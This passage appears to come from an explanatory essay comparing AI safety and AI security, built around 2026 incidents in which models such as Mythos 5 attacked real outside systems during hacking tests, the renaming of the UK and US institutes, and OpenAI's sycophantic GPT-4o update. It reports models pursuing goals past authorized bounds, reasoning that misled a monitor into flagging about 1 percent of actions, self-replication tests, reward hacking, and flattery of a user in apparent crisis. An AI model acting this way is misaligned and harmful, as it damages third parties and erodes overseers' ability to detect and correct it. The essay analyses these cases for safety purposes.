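But the AISI case is hard to describe as a containment error. The institute deliberately gave the models internet access, and its prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. The institute had not told the models how they could use the open internet, and it considers this omission a possible contributing cause. Closing a connection left open by mistake would not have prevented these actions, and it would not help customers who buy AI agents to do work online.

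A containment review can also overlook people outside the contract. In its postmortem, Irregular reported no evidence that a customer's systems had been breached. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward pointed out that Irregular's customers were the AI developers. The statement therefore did not cover the outside organizations whose systems the models had entered. Woodward thought it was probably true as intended but could mislead.

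### Asking why the model carried on

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which withdrew part of its July account. The models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task. In July the company had largely accepted this as the reason for the attacks, but it now regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

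Its researchers had since restarted the models from points in the original runs and edited the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system, so the model could recognize the evidence, but something about the run was biasing its interpretation.

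Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and uses "recklessness" for a model's willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The faults varied between models. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but that may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

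If the model is the problem, the remedies are mostly in training. Anthropic recommends removing training tasks that reward cheating and adding impossible tasks that reward the model for giving up. It has also added tests for these behaviors before release. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to interpret because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and whenever a model did something harmful, its chain of thought showed it treating the simulation as fake in some way.

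The precaution needed can depend on why a model did something harmful. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum essay, argues that a simple text filter may be enough if the model had an innocent reason, but that a model deliberately subverting its developer would get around the filter, so the developer would need something stronger and more expensive.

Anthropic found an example of this when it tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the chain of thought and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 percent. A security engineer who installed that monitor without studying the model's reasoning would have had a control that failed in the most serious incident.

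Studying behavior has limits too. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and its newest models still do harmful things in the simulation. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, although it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation. Until someone can train the behavior away, outside companies with weak passwords depend on the test environment staying closed to protect them from the models.

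### Did a silo cause either problem?

The open connection is the better candidate. From early April 2026, Anthropic's security team led a company-wide effort to strengthen defenses, and about 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. They cut the number of accounts with access to customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and blocked outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters by default. In August the company wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterward.

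The silo explanation requires that people with security training could have caught the problem, and the AISI's discovery is evidence that they could. The comparison is inexact because the AISI was running the test itself, while Anthropic's incidents took place in a contractor's environment. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the communication gap may have been between organizations as much as between departments.

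A silo explains much less about the model's behavior. Anthropic's safety researchers had described milder forms of it in earlier reports. They had built training tasks that might have reduced it, and the company trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. There was also weak evidence that the extra tasks made the model lazier.

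Anthropic now considers that decision a mistake. The people responsible had seen the problem, but their tests measured it poorly and acting on it seemed to have a downside. It is not clear that moving the decision to another department would have changed the result.

### Threat models and hazard analysis, step by step

Why would a large security effort miss a hacking test? Part of the answer may be in the method. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, identify three elements of a security problem: an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. A threat model built from them goes roughly like this:

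1. List what is worth protecting, such as customer data or model weights.
2. Name who might want to steal, alter or disable it, and what they are capable of.
3. Look for weaknesses they could use.
4. Choose defenses, assuming that the adversary will look for the weakest point.

The first step produces very little when applied to one of these exercises. The company under attack and its data are invented, and the machines have no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems. Because there is nothing to steal, there is no obvious thief, and a busy security team would reasonably move on. Anthropic acknowledged in July that a test containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing inside it is real. It has not said that a threat model misled it, but threat modeling would lead to the same impression.

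A hazard analysis begins with the harm instead:

1. Decide which losses matter, including losses to outsiders.
2. Identify the conditions that could lead to them. Here, one is that a model with hacking skills can reach a stranger's computer.
3. Work out how each condition could arise, even if every part works as designed.
4. Judge how severe and how likely each one is, then remove it, make it less likely or arrange to detect it.

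The third step would probably have identified several of the actual causes, none of which requires an attacker. Two companies could misunderstand who was closing the connection, a fictional company could share its name with a real one, or the intended target could be unreachable, leaving the model to look elsewhere.

Hazard analysis has the opposite weakness because the analyst may treat every cause as an accident. In the example above, an outsider could plant instructions in the test environment that get a powerful model to do the hacking for them. An analyst who considered only accidents would miss this attack.

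### Average harm and worst-case harm

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, trace this difference into the mathematics each field uses. Safety work often tries to make the average harm small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)]$$

Here $\theta$ is the design of the system, $x$ is a situation drawn from $D$, the mix of situations expected in ordinary use, and $L$ is the harm that results. Security work tries to limit the harm from the worst attack in a set $A$ of possible attacks:

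$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{a \in A}\; L(\theta, a)$$

Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a day and fails dangerously in one out of every million. Ordinary users will run into about ten failures a day, and a fix that prevents nine of them is a large improvement. An attacker who learns what triggers the failure can cause it every time, so a fix that leaves one trigger in place may do little to stop them.

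Each judgment is correct for its own purpose, and Qi and colleagues argue that people misunderstand each other when they don't state which one they are making. Their example is jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Critics say the bomb-making advice from a jailbroken model is too naive to be dangerous. A security researcher can agree and still count the broken safeguard as a failure, because the next model may give better advice.

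The 2026 incidents don't fit either formula neatly. No attacker was involved, but the models didn't find the open connection at random. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, during which the models kept trying different routes to the goal. The research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. A search this persistent finds weak points much as an attacker's would, so an estimate based on how often things go wrong in normal use would probably be far too low.

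### When developers overlook attackers

People who focus on accidents can miss attacks, just as security teams can miss accidents. Qi and colleagues found that a technical report on Meta's Llama 2 models used the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five uses was in a discussion of AI security. They found the same imbalance in other developers' reports, which seldom examined systematically how an attacker could exploit the model. Word counts are a crude measure, since a report can discuss attacks under the heading of safety. These reports also date from 2023.

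American makers of medical devices already had to manage the risk that a device would harm patients, but this did not reliably lead them to consider hackers. The Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to consider it. Qi and colleagues take this as a warning that a general duty to manage risk may not be enough, and argue that rules for AI should name both safety and security.

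Funding rules can create the same omission. The US National Science Foundation's program on safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries, while the Defense Department's research agency funded such research under a separate program. A researcher in the first program could ignore attackers and still meet the grant's requirements, so the omission seems to reflect a narrow remit more than selective perception.

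### Can definitions settle who is responsible?

Disagreement over terms is part of the difficulty. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (February 2025) agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats, but disagreed about what AI safety includes. Lin and colleagues propose separating the two by intent, so that safety means preventing unintended harm and security means protecting against people who intend to cause harm.

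They illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that the recipient can detect accidental errors. The checksum doesn't protect against someone who alters the message deliberately, because that person can calculate a new one to match. Detecting deliberate changes requires a secret key. A good safety measure can therefore be useless for security, so an organization may need experts in both.

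Intent is less helpful for assigning the 2026 incidents to a department. There was no human attacker, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular meant to harm the outside companies, which would make the incidents a safety failure. But an uninvited program had used a weak password or an unprotected page to get into those companies' systems, and their security staff would rightly treat that as a break-in. Lin and colleagues recognize that a safety flaw can create a security risk, as happened here, and that a security breach can cause a safety failure.

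Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, draws the line between security and safety differently. Security enforces a boundary that a system's owner has chosen, while safety means that society tolerates the risk from the whole system, including the people who use it. Singhal argues that most of what AI companies call safety is security, because the companies write the limits and then check whether the model stays inside them. On this view, people who say a model "went rogue" are describing a gap in human judgment as if it were an act of the machine.

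On this view, a better-sealed test and a better-behaved model are both worth having, but both accounts of the incidents leave out the fact that the outside companies never agreed to bear any of the risk. Singhal's argument depends heavily on its choice of definitions, and Singhal accepts that restricting a model can reduce real harm whatever people call it.

Singhal takes the idea that safety is a property of the whole system from the engineer Nancy Leveson, who has also argued for analyzing safety and security with one method. In an analysis that starts from the loss, an attacker is one possible cause, alongside a wrong setting or an unclear contract. For the hacking tests, a single question about how a model could reach a stranger's computer would cover both Irregular's open connection and the escape from OpenAI's sealed environment.

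A shared method would give safety and security engineers a reason to work on the same document, but they would still lack each other's knowledge. A safety engineer can list "attacker" as a cause without knowing what an attacker would try, and a security engineer who lists "model misbehaves" may not know that an impossible task makes misbehavior more likely.

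## The British and American institutes that dropped "safety" from their names

The AISI, whose security team noticed its own hacking test going wrong, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security". In June, the US government turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both governments published lists of what the renamed institutes should look for, and the British government also said what its institute would not cover. Companies rarely publish a remit in this much detail.

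### The British remit before and after

Rishi Sunak's government launched the British institute in November 2023 with a broad remit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

The institute then did some early work on bias. Its first research plans included a tool for analyzing training data for bias, according to the British technology trade association techUK (2024). It also released early case studies on misuse and bias, according to *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations*, a summary by We Count, a project on inclusive AI. In February 2024 the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, announced in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, would lead its work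 on "societal impacts".

That October the AI Security Institute, then still called the AI Safety Institute, listed societal impacts among its testing priorities, alongside misuse and autonomous systems. Its examples of societal impacts were psychological, such as whether a model could manipulate people's beliefs and whether the model's advice was safe. None was about bias, which may have been becoming a lower priority before any minister excluded it.

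Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the defense ministry's science laboratory, and its new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the British interior ministry.

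Ministers were less clear about how much was changing. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit, which named bias as one of the risks to explore, though it fits the institute's later work better.

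The institute's website changed too. *The AI Security era has begun*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes a Politico report that "societal resilience" had replaced "societal impacts" as a reason for testing models. References to "unequal outcomes" and to harming individual welfare had disappeared. The AI Safety Institute's stated mission was to minimize "surprise to the UK and humanity", while the AI Security Institute's is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The new mission does not mention security, and on its own it would cover almost any risk from advanced AI.

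### The American remit

The US Department of Commerce announced its institute's new name on June 3 in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and said they would no longer limit innovators. CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency.

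The US Department of Commerce gave CAISI both technical and commercial duties. It would help industry write voluntary standards, arrange voluntary testing agreements with developers, and evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

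The list of duties does not mention safety, bias or loss of control. A strict reading of the word "demonstrable" could also exclude loss of control. An evaluator can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws by giving it some software, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a future model might escape human control.

Observers disagreed about how deep the change went. Carvao (2025) called it a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented it as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported a greater focus on the potential of commercial AI alongside continued evaluation of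 safety and vulnerabilities.

Some testing continued. In late 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. That assessment fits CAISI's new duties, but the old institute could also have done it.

### What the British institute went on to study

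The table roughly compares the AI Security Institute's work before and after the renaming, using its blog posts and published priorities. The blog lists 25 posts from February 2024 up to the renaming and 72 from then until late October 2026.

| Topic | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | In the 2023 remit; an early case study and a planned tool; no post titles | Outside the remit; no post titles |
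| Cyberattacks | Already a testing priority; no post titles with "cyber" | Ten post titles with "cyber", all from 2026 |
| Fraud and other crime | No dedicated team | A criminal misuse team, with work on fraud and child abuse images |
| Loss of control | In the 2023 remit; early work on autonomous systems | More than a dozen posts on control, sabotage, misalignment and related subjects |
| Emotional and social effects | "Societal impacts", including manipulation and advice | "Human influence" and "societal resilience", including sycophancy and emotional dependence |

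Blog post titles are a crude measure, since a post on something else can contain a test for bias. The AI Security Institute also keeps some of its work secret. *Our Research Agenda*, which it published in May 2025, omits the details of its research on dangerous science, so the blog probably understates its work on chemical and biological weapons.

Work on crime grew most directly because of the renaming. The AI Security Institute advertised in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* for people to track scams, impersonation and cybercrime. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) connects the recruitment to the new remit.

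The growth in cyber work is harder to attribute to the renaming. None of the ten titles appeared in the first year after it. By 2026 the institute was finding that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and any organization testing AI would have had reason to study that. The renaming may still have made the work easier to staff and fund.

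### Loss of control stayed in the remit

The AI Security Institute still worked on harms that don't involve an attacker, though its new name might suggest a focus on terrorists and hackers. A month after the renaming, its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* listed developers losing control of highly intelligent systems among the risks the institute was working on. The institute's research agenda gave autonomous systems their own team.

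That team used methods from safety engineering. To map how an AI system could escape oversight, it adapted fault tree analysis, which starts with an accident and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. It also used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe interactions between parts that may each be working correctly. The criminal misuse team wrote threat models with the police and the Home Office, so a single institute with "Security" in its name was using both safety and security methods.

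The AI Security Institute also made its tests more specific. It turned a general fear, that a model might copy itself across the internet, into 50 smaller tasks, such as secretly copying a model's weights while completing legitimate work. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, and that it had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The success rates measure what a model can do when told to, so they are little evidence of how likely it is to try on its own.

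In February 2026 the British institute announced 60 grants for research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The grants came from a fund that the institute and its partners had increased to £27 million. In October, after Mythos 5 had attacked outside systems during the institute's own test, the institute published a study of why the model had done so. An investigation concerned only with security could have examined just the network.

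The security label may even have helped this risk reach ministers. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government said it would explore strengthening a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. It has not yet decided on the measures.

### "Societal resilience" and the psychological work

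Much of the "societal impacts" work survived under other names. In 2024 the institute wanted to know whether AI advice was safe and beneficial. Its 2025 agenda included plans to test whether advice on health, relationships or careers improved or harmed users' wellbeing. The human influence team was also studying one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, which can leave people open to manipulation.

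Societal resilience was a new area of research in 2025, so it was more than a replacement label. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* listed the team's four priorities: overreliance on AI in critical services, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. It noted that chatbots had already influenced young people toward self-harm. In April 2026 the institute added a study of how the phrasing of a user's message affects sycophancy. McKinsey's survey of companies included neither sycophancy nor emotional dependence.

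Some of this continuity probably comes from the staff. Summerfield, the psychologist hired to lead the societal impacts work, was still a research director in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute's remit evidently allows for both a psychologist's interests and an intelligence official's.

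"Unequal outcomes" has no such obvious successor. The resilience team studies which groups are most at risk, and the human influence team wanted to know whether some groups are easier for AI to deceive. Both questions are about vulnerability, which overlaps with discrimination, but researchers asking them can miss cases like the invented county's benefits chatbot, which did not exploit any weakness of dialect speakers. A researcher studying reliability might still catch the problem, but would have to compare the chatbot's performance across dialects, which looks a lot like the work ministers had excluded.

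### The argument for a narrower remit

Ministers had good arguments for limiting the institute's work. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over 18 months. A government institute can work on these with the intelligence services and weapons scientists. Universities can test a chatbot for bias, but few could safely or legally test how much it helps someone build a weapon. If staff and money are limited, it makes sense to give the institute the work that nobody else can do.

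Kyle also told Parliament that the institute's work did not center on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which suggests a separate reason for the exclusion. People disagree politically about what fair treatment requires, and a body close to the intelligence services may be the wrong one to settle that disagreement, particularly when it involves speech.

The ministers' case on loss of control has held up well. Kyle's letter cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Hogarth said much the same at the time, and the institute's publications since then support what he said.

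Transformer welcomed the renaming for a different reason. It argued that combining AI ethics with AI safety had made it harder to act on catastrophic risks, because Republicans would block a whole package over one part they disliked. It called bias very important but "politically intractable in the near future", and read the change as a refocus on catastrophic risk. It also thought the British government was mostly trying to please President Trump. The British institute has practical reasons to care about the US government's views, because it tests American companies' models with their consent.

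Experience so far supports only part of this argument. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But the institute still has no legal power to make companies share their models. Transformer reported in February 2025 that Kyle intended to make testing compulsory. That law had not passed 21 months after bias was dropped from the remit, although nobody can say whether a broader institute would have done better.

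In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) read the two renamings the other way, as part of a shift in which checking for catastrophic risks before release stopped being the main public aim. They acknowledge that the British institute's testing has expanded. They object partly to the public language and partly to the evidence, since a model that hides its aims during a test can produce the same results as one with no hidden aims. The British institute's choice of topics fits Transformer's reading better, but its output does not resolve Seth and Sankarapu's doubt about what such tests can prove.

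### Where bias work was supposed to go

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, and Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, objected that bias and discrimination would no longer have an official body responsible for them. Kyle replied that his department handled them through other work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias, and work on AI assurance, which helps organizations adopt AI responsibly.

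Neither program is a close substitute. By 2026 the AISI had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their public release. A fault found at that stage can be fixed before it spreads to the hospitals, employers and councils that build on the model. Kyle did not say that either program would test the newest models for discrimination before release, so by his account no one seems to have been responsible for that testing.

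The arrangement also depended on Kyle's department continuing to exist. In July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap the department and redistribute its functions, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Institute for Government, a think tank, says the Cabinet Office and a new prime minister's office are responsible for AI. The fairness work may have moved too, but no one can tell from Kyle's assurance which minister to ask about it now.

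The loss in February 2025 was probably small, because the institute had published so little on bias. The larger loss may be research that never started. Sycophancy was a minor subject in 2024, and the institute's researchers could take it up when it began to look serious. They would find it much harder to take up discrimination in the same way.

### Can a national-security frame lower the standard?

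The AI Now Institute, an American research group, raised another objection through its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf. She welcomed signs that the AISI might examine the dangers of military AI, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would let systems be approved before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. The British government had announced the renaming alongside an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

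*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) sets out the fuller argument, beginning with the question of how safe is safe enough. A society first decides how much risk it will tolerate. Above that threshold somebody has to act, and engineers have to show that a particular system stays below it. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed this approach for nuclear power during the Cold War. He proposed an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year. He thought technologists should measure the risk and the public's representatives should decide whether to accept it.

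Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody has made this decision for AI, which has let developers make it themselves. Developers say that falling behind China would be worse than deploying an imperfect system, so the acceptable level of risk rises without public debate. The comparison with Starr is effective because he also worked during an arms race, and the United States still set limits for nuclear plants.

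They also object to the method. The British institute, like the US Defense Department, relies on what they call "capabilities evaluation", which measures what a model can do across general tasks. Traditional safety engineers ask whether a specific system is safe enough for a specific use. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. For the most critical equipment, a common engineering standard allows a safety function to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A 60 percent score on a self-replication test can't be compared with that limit, because it measures an ability rather than how often a safeguard fails.

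One of their examples suggests that bias can be a serious security problem. They cite reporting that Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, although such models have poor accuracy in Arabic. A fairness researcher would describe this as unequal performance between languages. In a military system, it could contribute to choosing the wrong target. An institute told to study security but not bias might have trouble deciding whether the fault was within its remit.

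The evidence does not show that the British renaming itself lowered a standard. Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about American military AI and did not compare the institute's tests before and after the change. The institute may not have had a standard to lower. In January 2024, when it still had "Safety" in its name, techUK reported that its results would inform companies' decisions but that it would not approve or reject models for release. The fear about industry partnerships also looks overstated so far. The institute has published damaging findings about Anthropic's Mythos 5, and in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models, though outsiders cannot know what it decided not to publish. The argument about lowered standards would apply more strongly if ministers began to treat a good result in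 the institute's general tests as permission to use a model in a weapon or a power station.

### A written exclusion

Ministers openly removed bias from the British institute's remit. They knew about the problem, since they named it and listed other programs that were supposed to deal with it. The case is therefore good evidence that a remit can remove a risk from a team's view, but it does little to show that security professionals unconsciously overlook what their training leaves out.

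The rest of the institute's work also suggests that a security outlook was not narrowing what the staff noticed. Emotional dependence and sycophancy usually involve no attacker and no crime, so they should have been among the first subjects to be dropped, but work on both continued under a former intelligence official. The clearest break was in the subject that ministers had excluded by name.

Difficulty of measurement does not explain well why the institute dropped bias but kept a risk that is extremely hard to measure. Seth and Sankarapu consider ordinary behavioral tests sufficient for setting limits on bias, but not for showing that a model has no hidden objectives. Stanford HAI is less optimistic about measuring fairness, though researchers can at least test for bias in a defined setting.

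A political motive is more plausible. A few days before the renaming, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". If Transformer is right about the British motive, ministers judged that keeping bias in the remit would lose them goodwill in Washington. Kyle did not give that as a reason, and his stated reasons are sensible enough that they could have led to the same decision. Either way, the institute's researchers received the same instruction, whatever they thought of the risk.

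The American omission of loss of control is harder to explain. Lutnick's department did not announce that CAISI would ignore it. Officials may have left it out deliberately, assumed that "security" covered it, or not thought of it. Only the last would be selective perception.

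## OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, tells them not to be sycophantic, and nobody at the company had excluded flattery from review the way British ministers excluded bias. But on April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update praised users so extravagantly that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them.

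OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on May 2, the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That November, the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The accounts agree on most of the sequence of events but differ on how clearly anyone warned the company.

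### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers train the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

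The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 90 percent of the weight, the honest answer wins 7.6 to 5.4. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins 7 to 6, and training pushes the model toward flattery although nobody asked for it.

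### The checks before launch

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the winning version was called HH internally. HH went through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it looked for | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (automated tests on fixed sets of prompts) | Math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
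| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test (some users get the new version, and the company compares their reactions) | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Whether the model's behavior feels right in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

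The safety tests that could block a launch were designed around something close to a security department's threat model, in which the user is the adversary. A user who wants approval for a reckless decision does not fit that model. The questions about suicide and health came closer to covering this case, but tests built around obviously dangerous subjects could still miss a model that encourages reckless decisions in ordinary conversations about marriage or savings. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (invented facts), but it used those tests mostly to track progress, and they could not directly block a launch.

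OpenAI ran two further checks on some releases: it red-teamed only frontier models and risky new products, and it tested only frontier models for catastrophic abilities such as helping to make bioweapons. It expected HH to be a fairly subtle update, so HH probably didn't qualify for either check.

The A/B test had a different weakness. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, then counted thumbs-ups to decide whether the training had worked. If users reward flattery, that bias affects both the training and the test, so a good test result can't rule out that the model has become more flattering.

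Averages can also hide a rare harm, as they did with the invented county's chatbot. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users. Even if HH had affected all seven badly, the overall satisfaction score would hardly have changed.

### What the testers said

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a member of the team said it had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

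OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. In its post, it acknowledges that people at the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but says that testers did not explicitly flag it in HH and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The accounts are compatible if the testers discussed sycophancy on Slack but recorded only a general unease in their formal feedback. People may also have remembered the warning as more specific once they knew how the launch had gone, while OpenAI had a reason to remember it as vague.

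In both accounts, OpenAI had to choose between the test results and the testers' subjective doubts, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The company now calls this decision "the wrong call", but neither of its posts names the person who made it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but in July 2025 Georgetown Law still listed who authorized the release as an open question.

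### Which teams were looking for which harms

Model Behavior, a research group of about 14 people, was not one of the safety teams, which worked under Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Heidecke's work covered model alignment and the evaluation of dangerous abilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Turley came from consumer technology companies, and his product team tracked how many people returned to ChatGPT each day or week.

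An OpenAI investigations team searched past conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. It was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In March, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders had received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the matter, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI did not see how widespread such conversations were.

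Some of OpenAI's safety researchers were studying this kind of problem. In the fall of 2024 they worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But the finding gave OpenAI a reason to treat a rise in daily use as a possible warning, while the product team was treating it as a success.

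OpenAI says that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its process for releasing models. This is the best evidence for a silo in the episode, because the company employed people who understood the risk but had not turned their knowledge into a test that HH had to pass.

The problem was older than ChatGPT. In 2020, users of Replika, a companion chatbot, were becoming attached to characters that ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology's answers to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued over whether to intervene or let adults do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". A ban on sexual material is much easier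 to write and enforce than a rule about dependence, but it left the emotional part of the problem largely unsolved. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

### Why the warning lost

The first of the five explanations, that nobody saw the problem, fails for HH. The other four each have some support, though the measurement explanation is weaker than it looks. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public datasets that OpenAI could have used. OpenAI was already working on a test when it released HH. Existing tests might have missed some of the emotional effects, since much of the earlier research concerned models that agree with a user's opinions or mistaken facts. Even so, a rough test would have given the testers a number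 to weigh against the A/B results.

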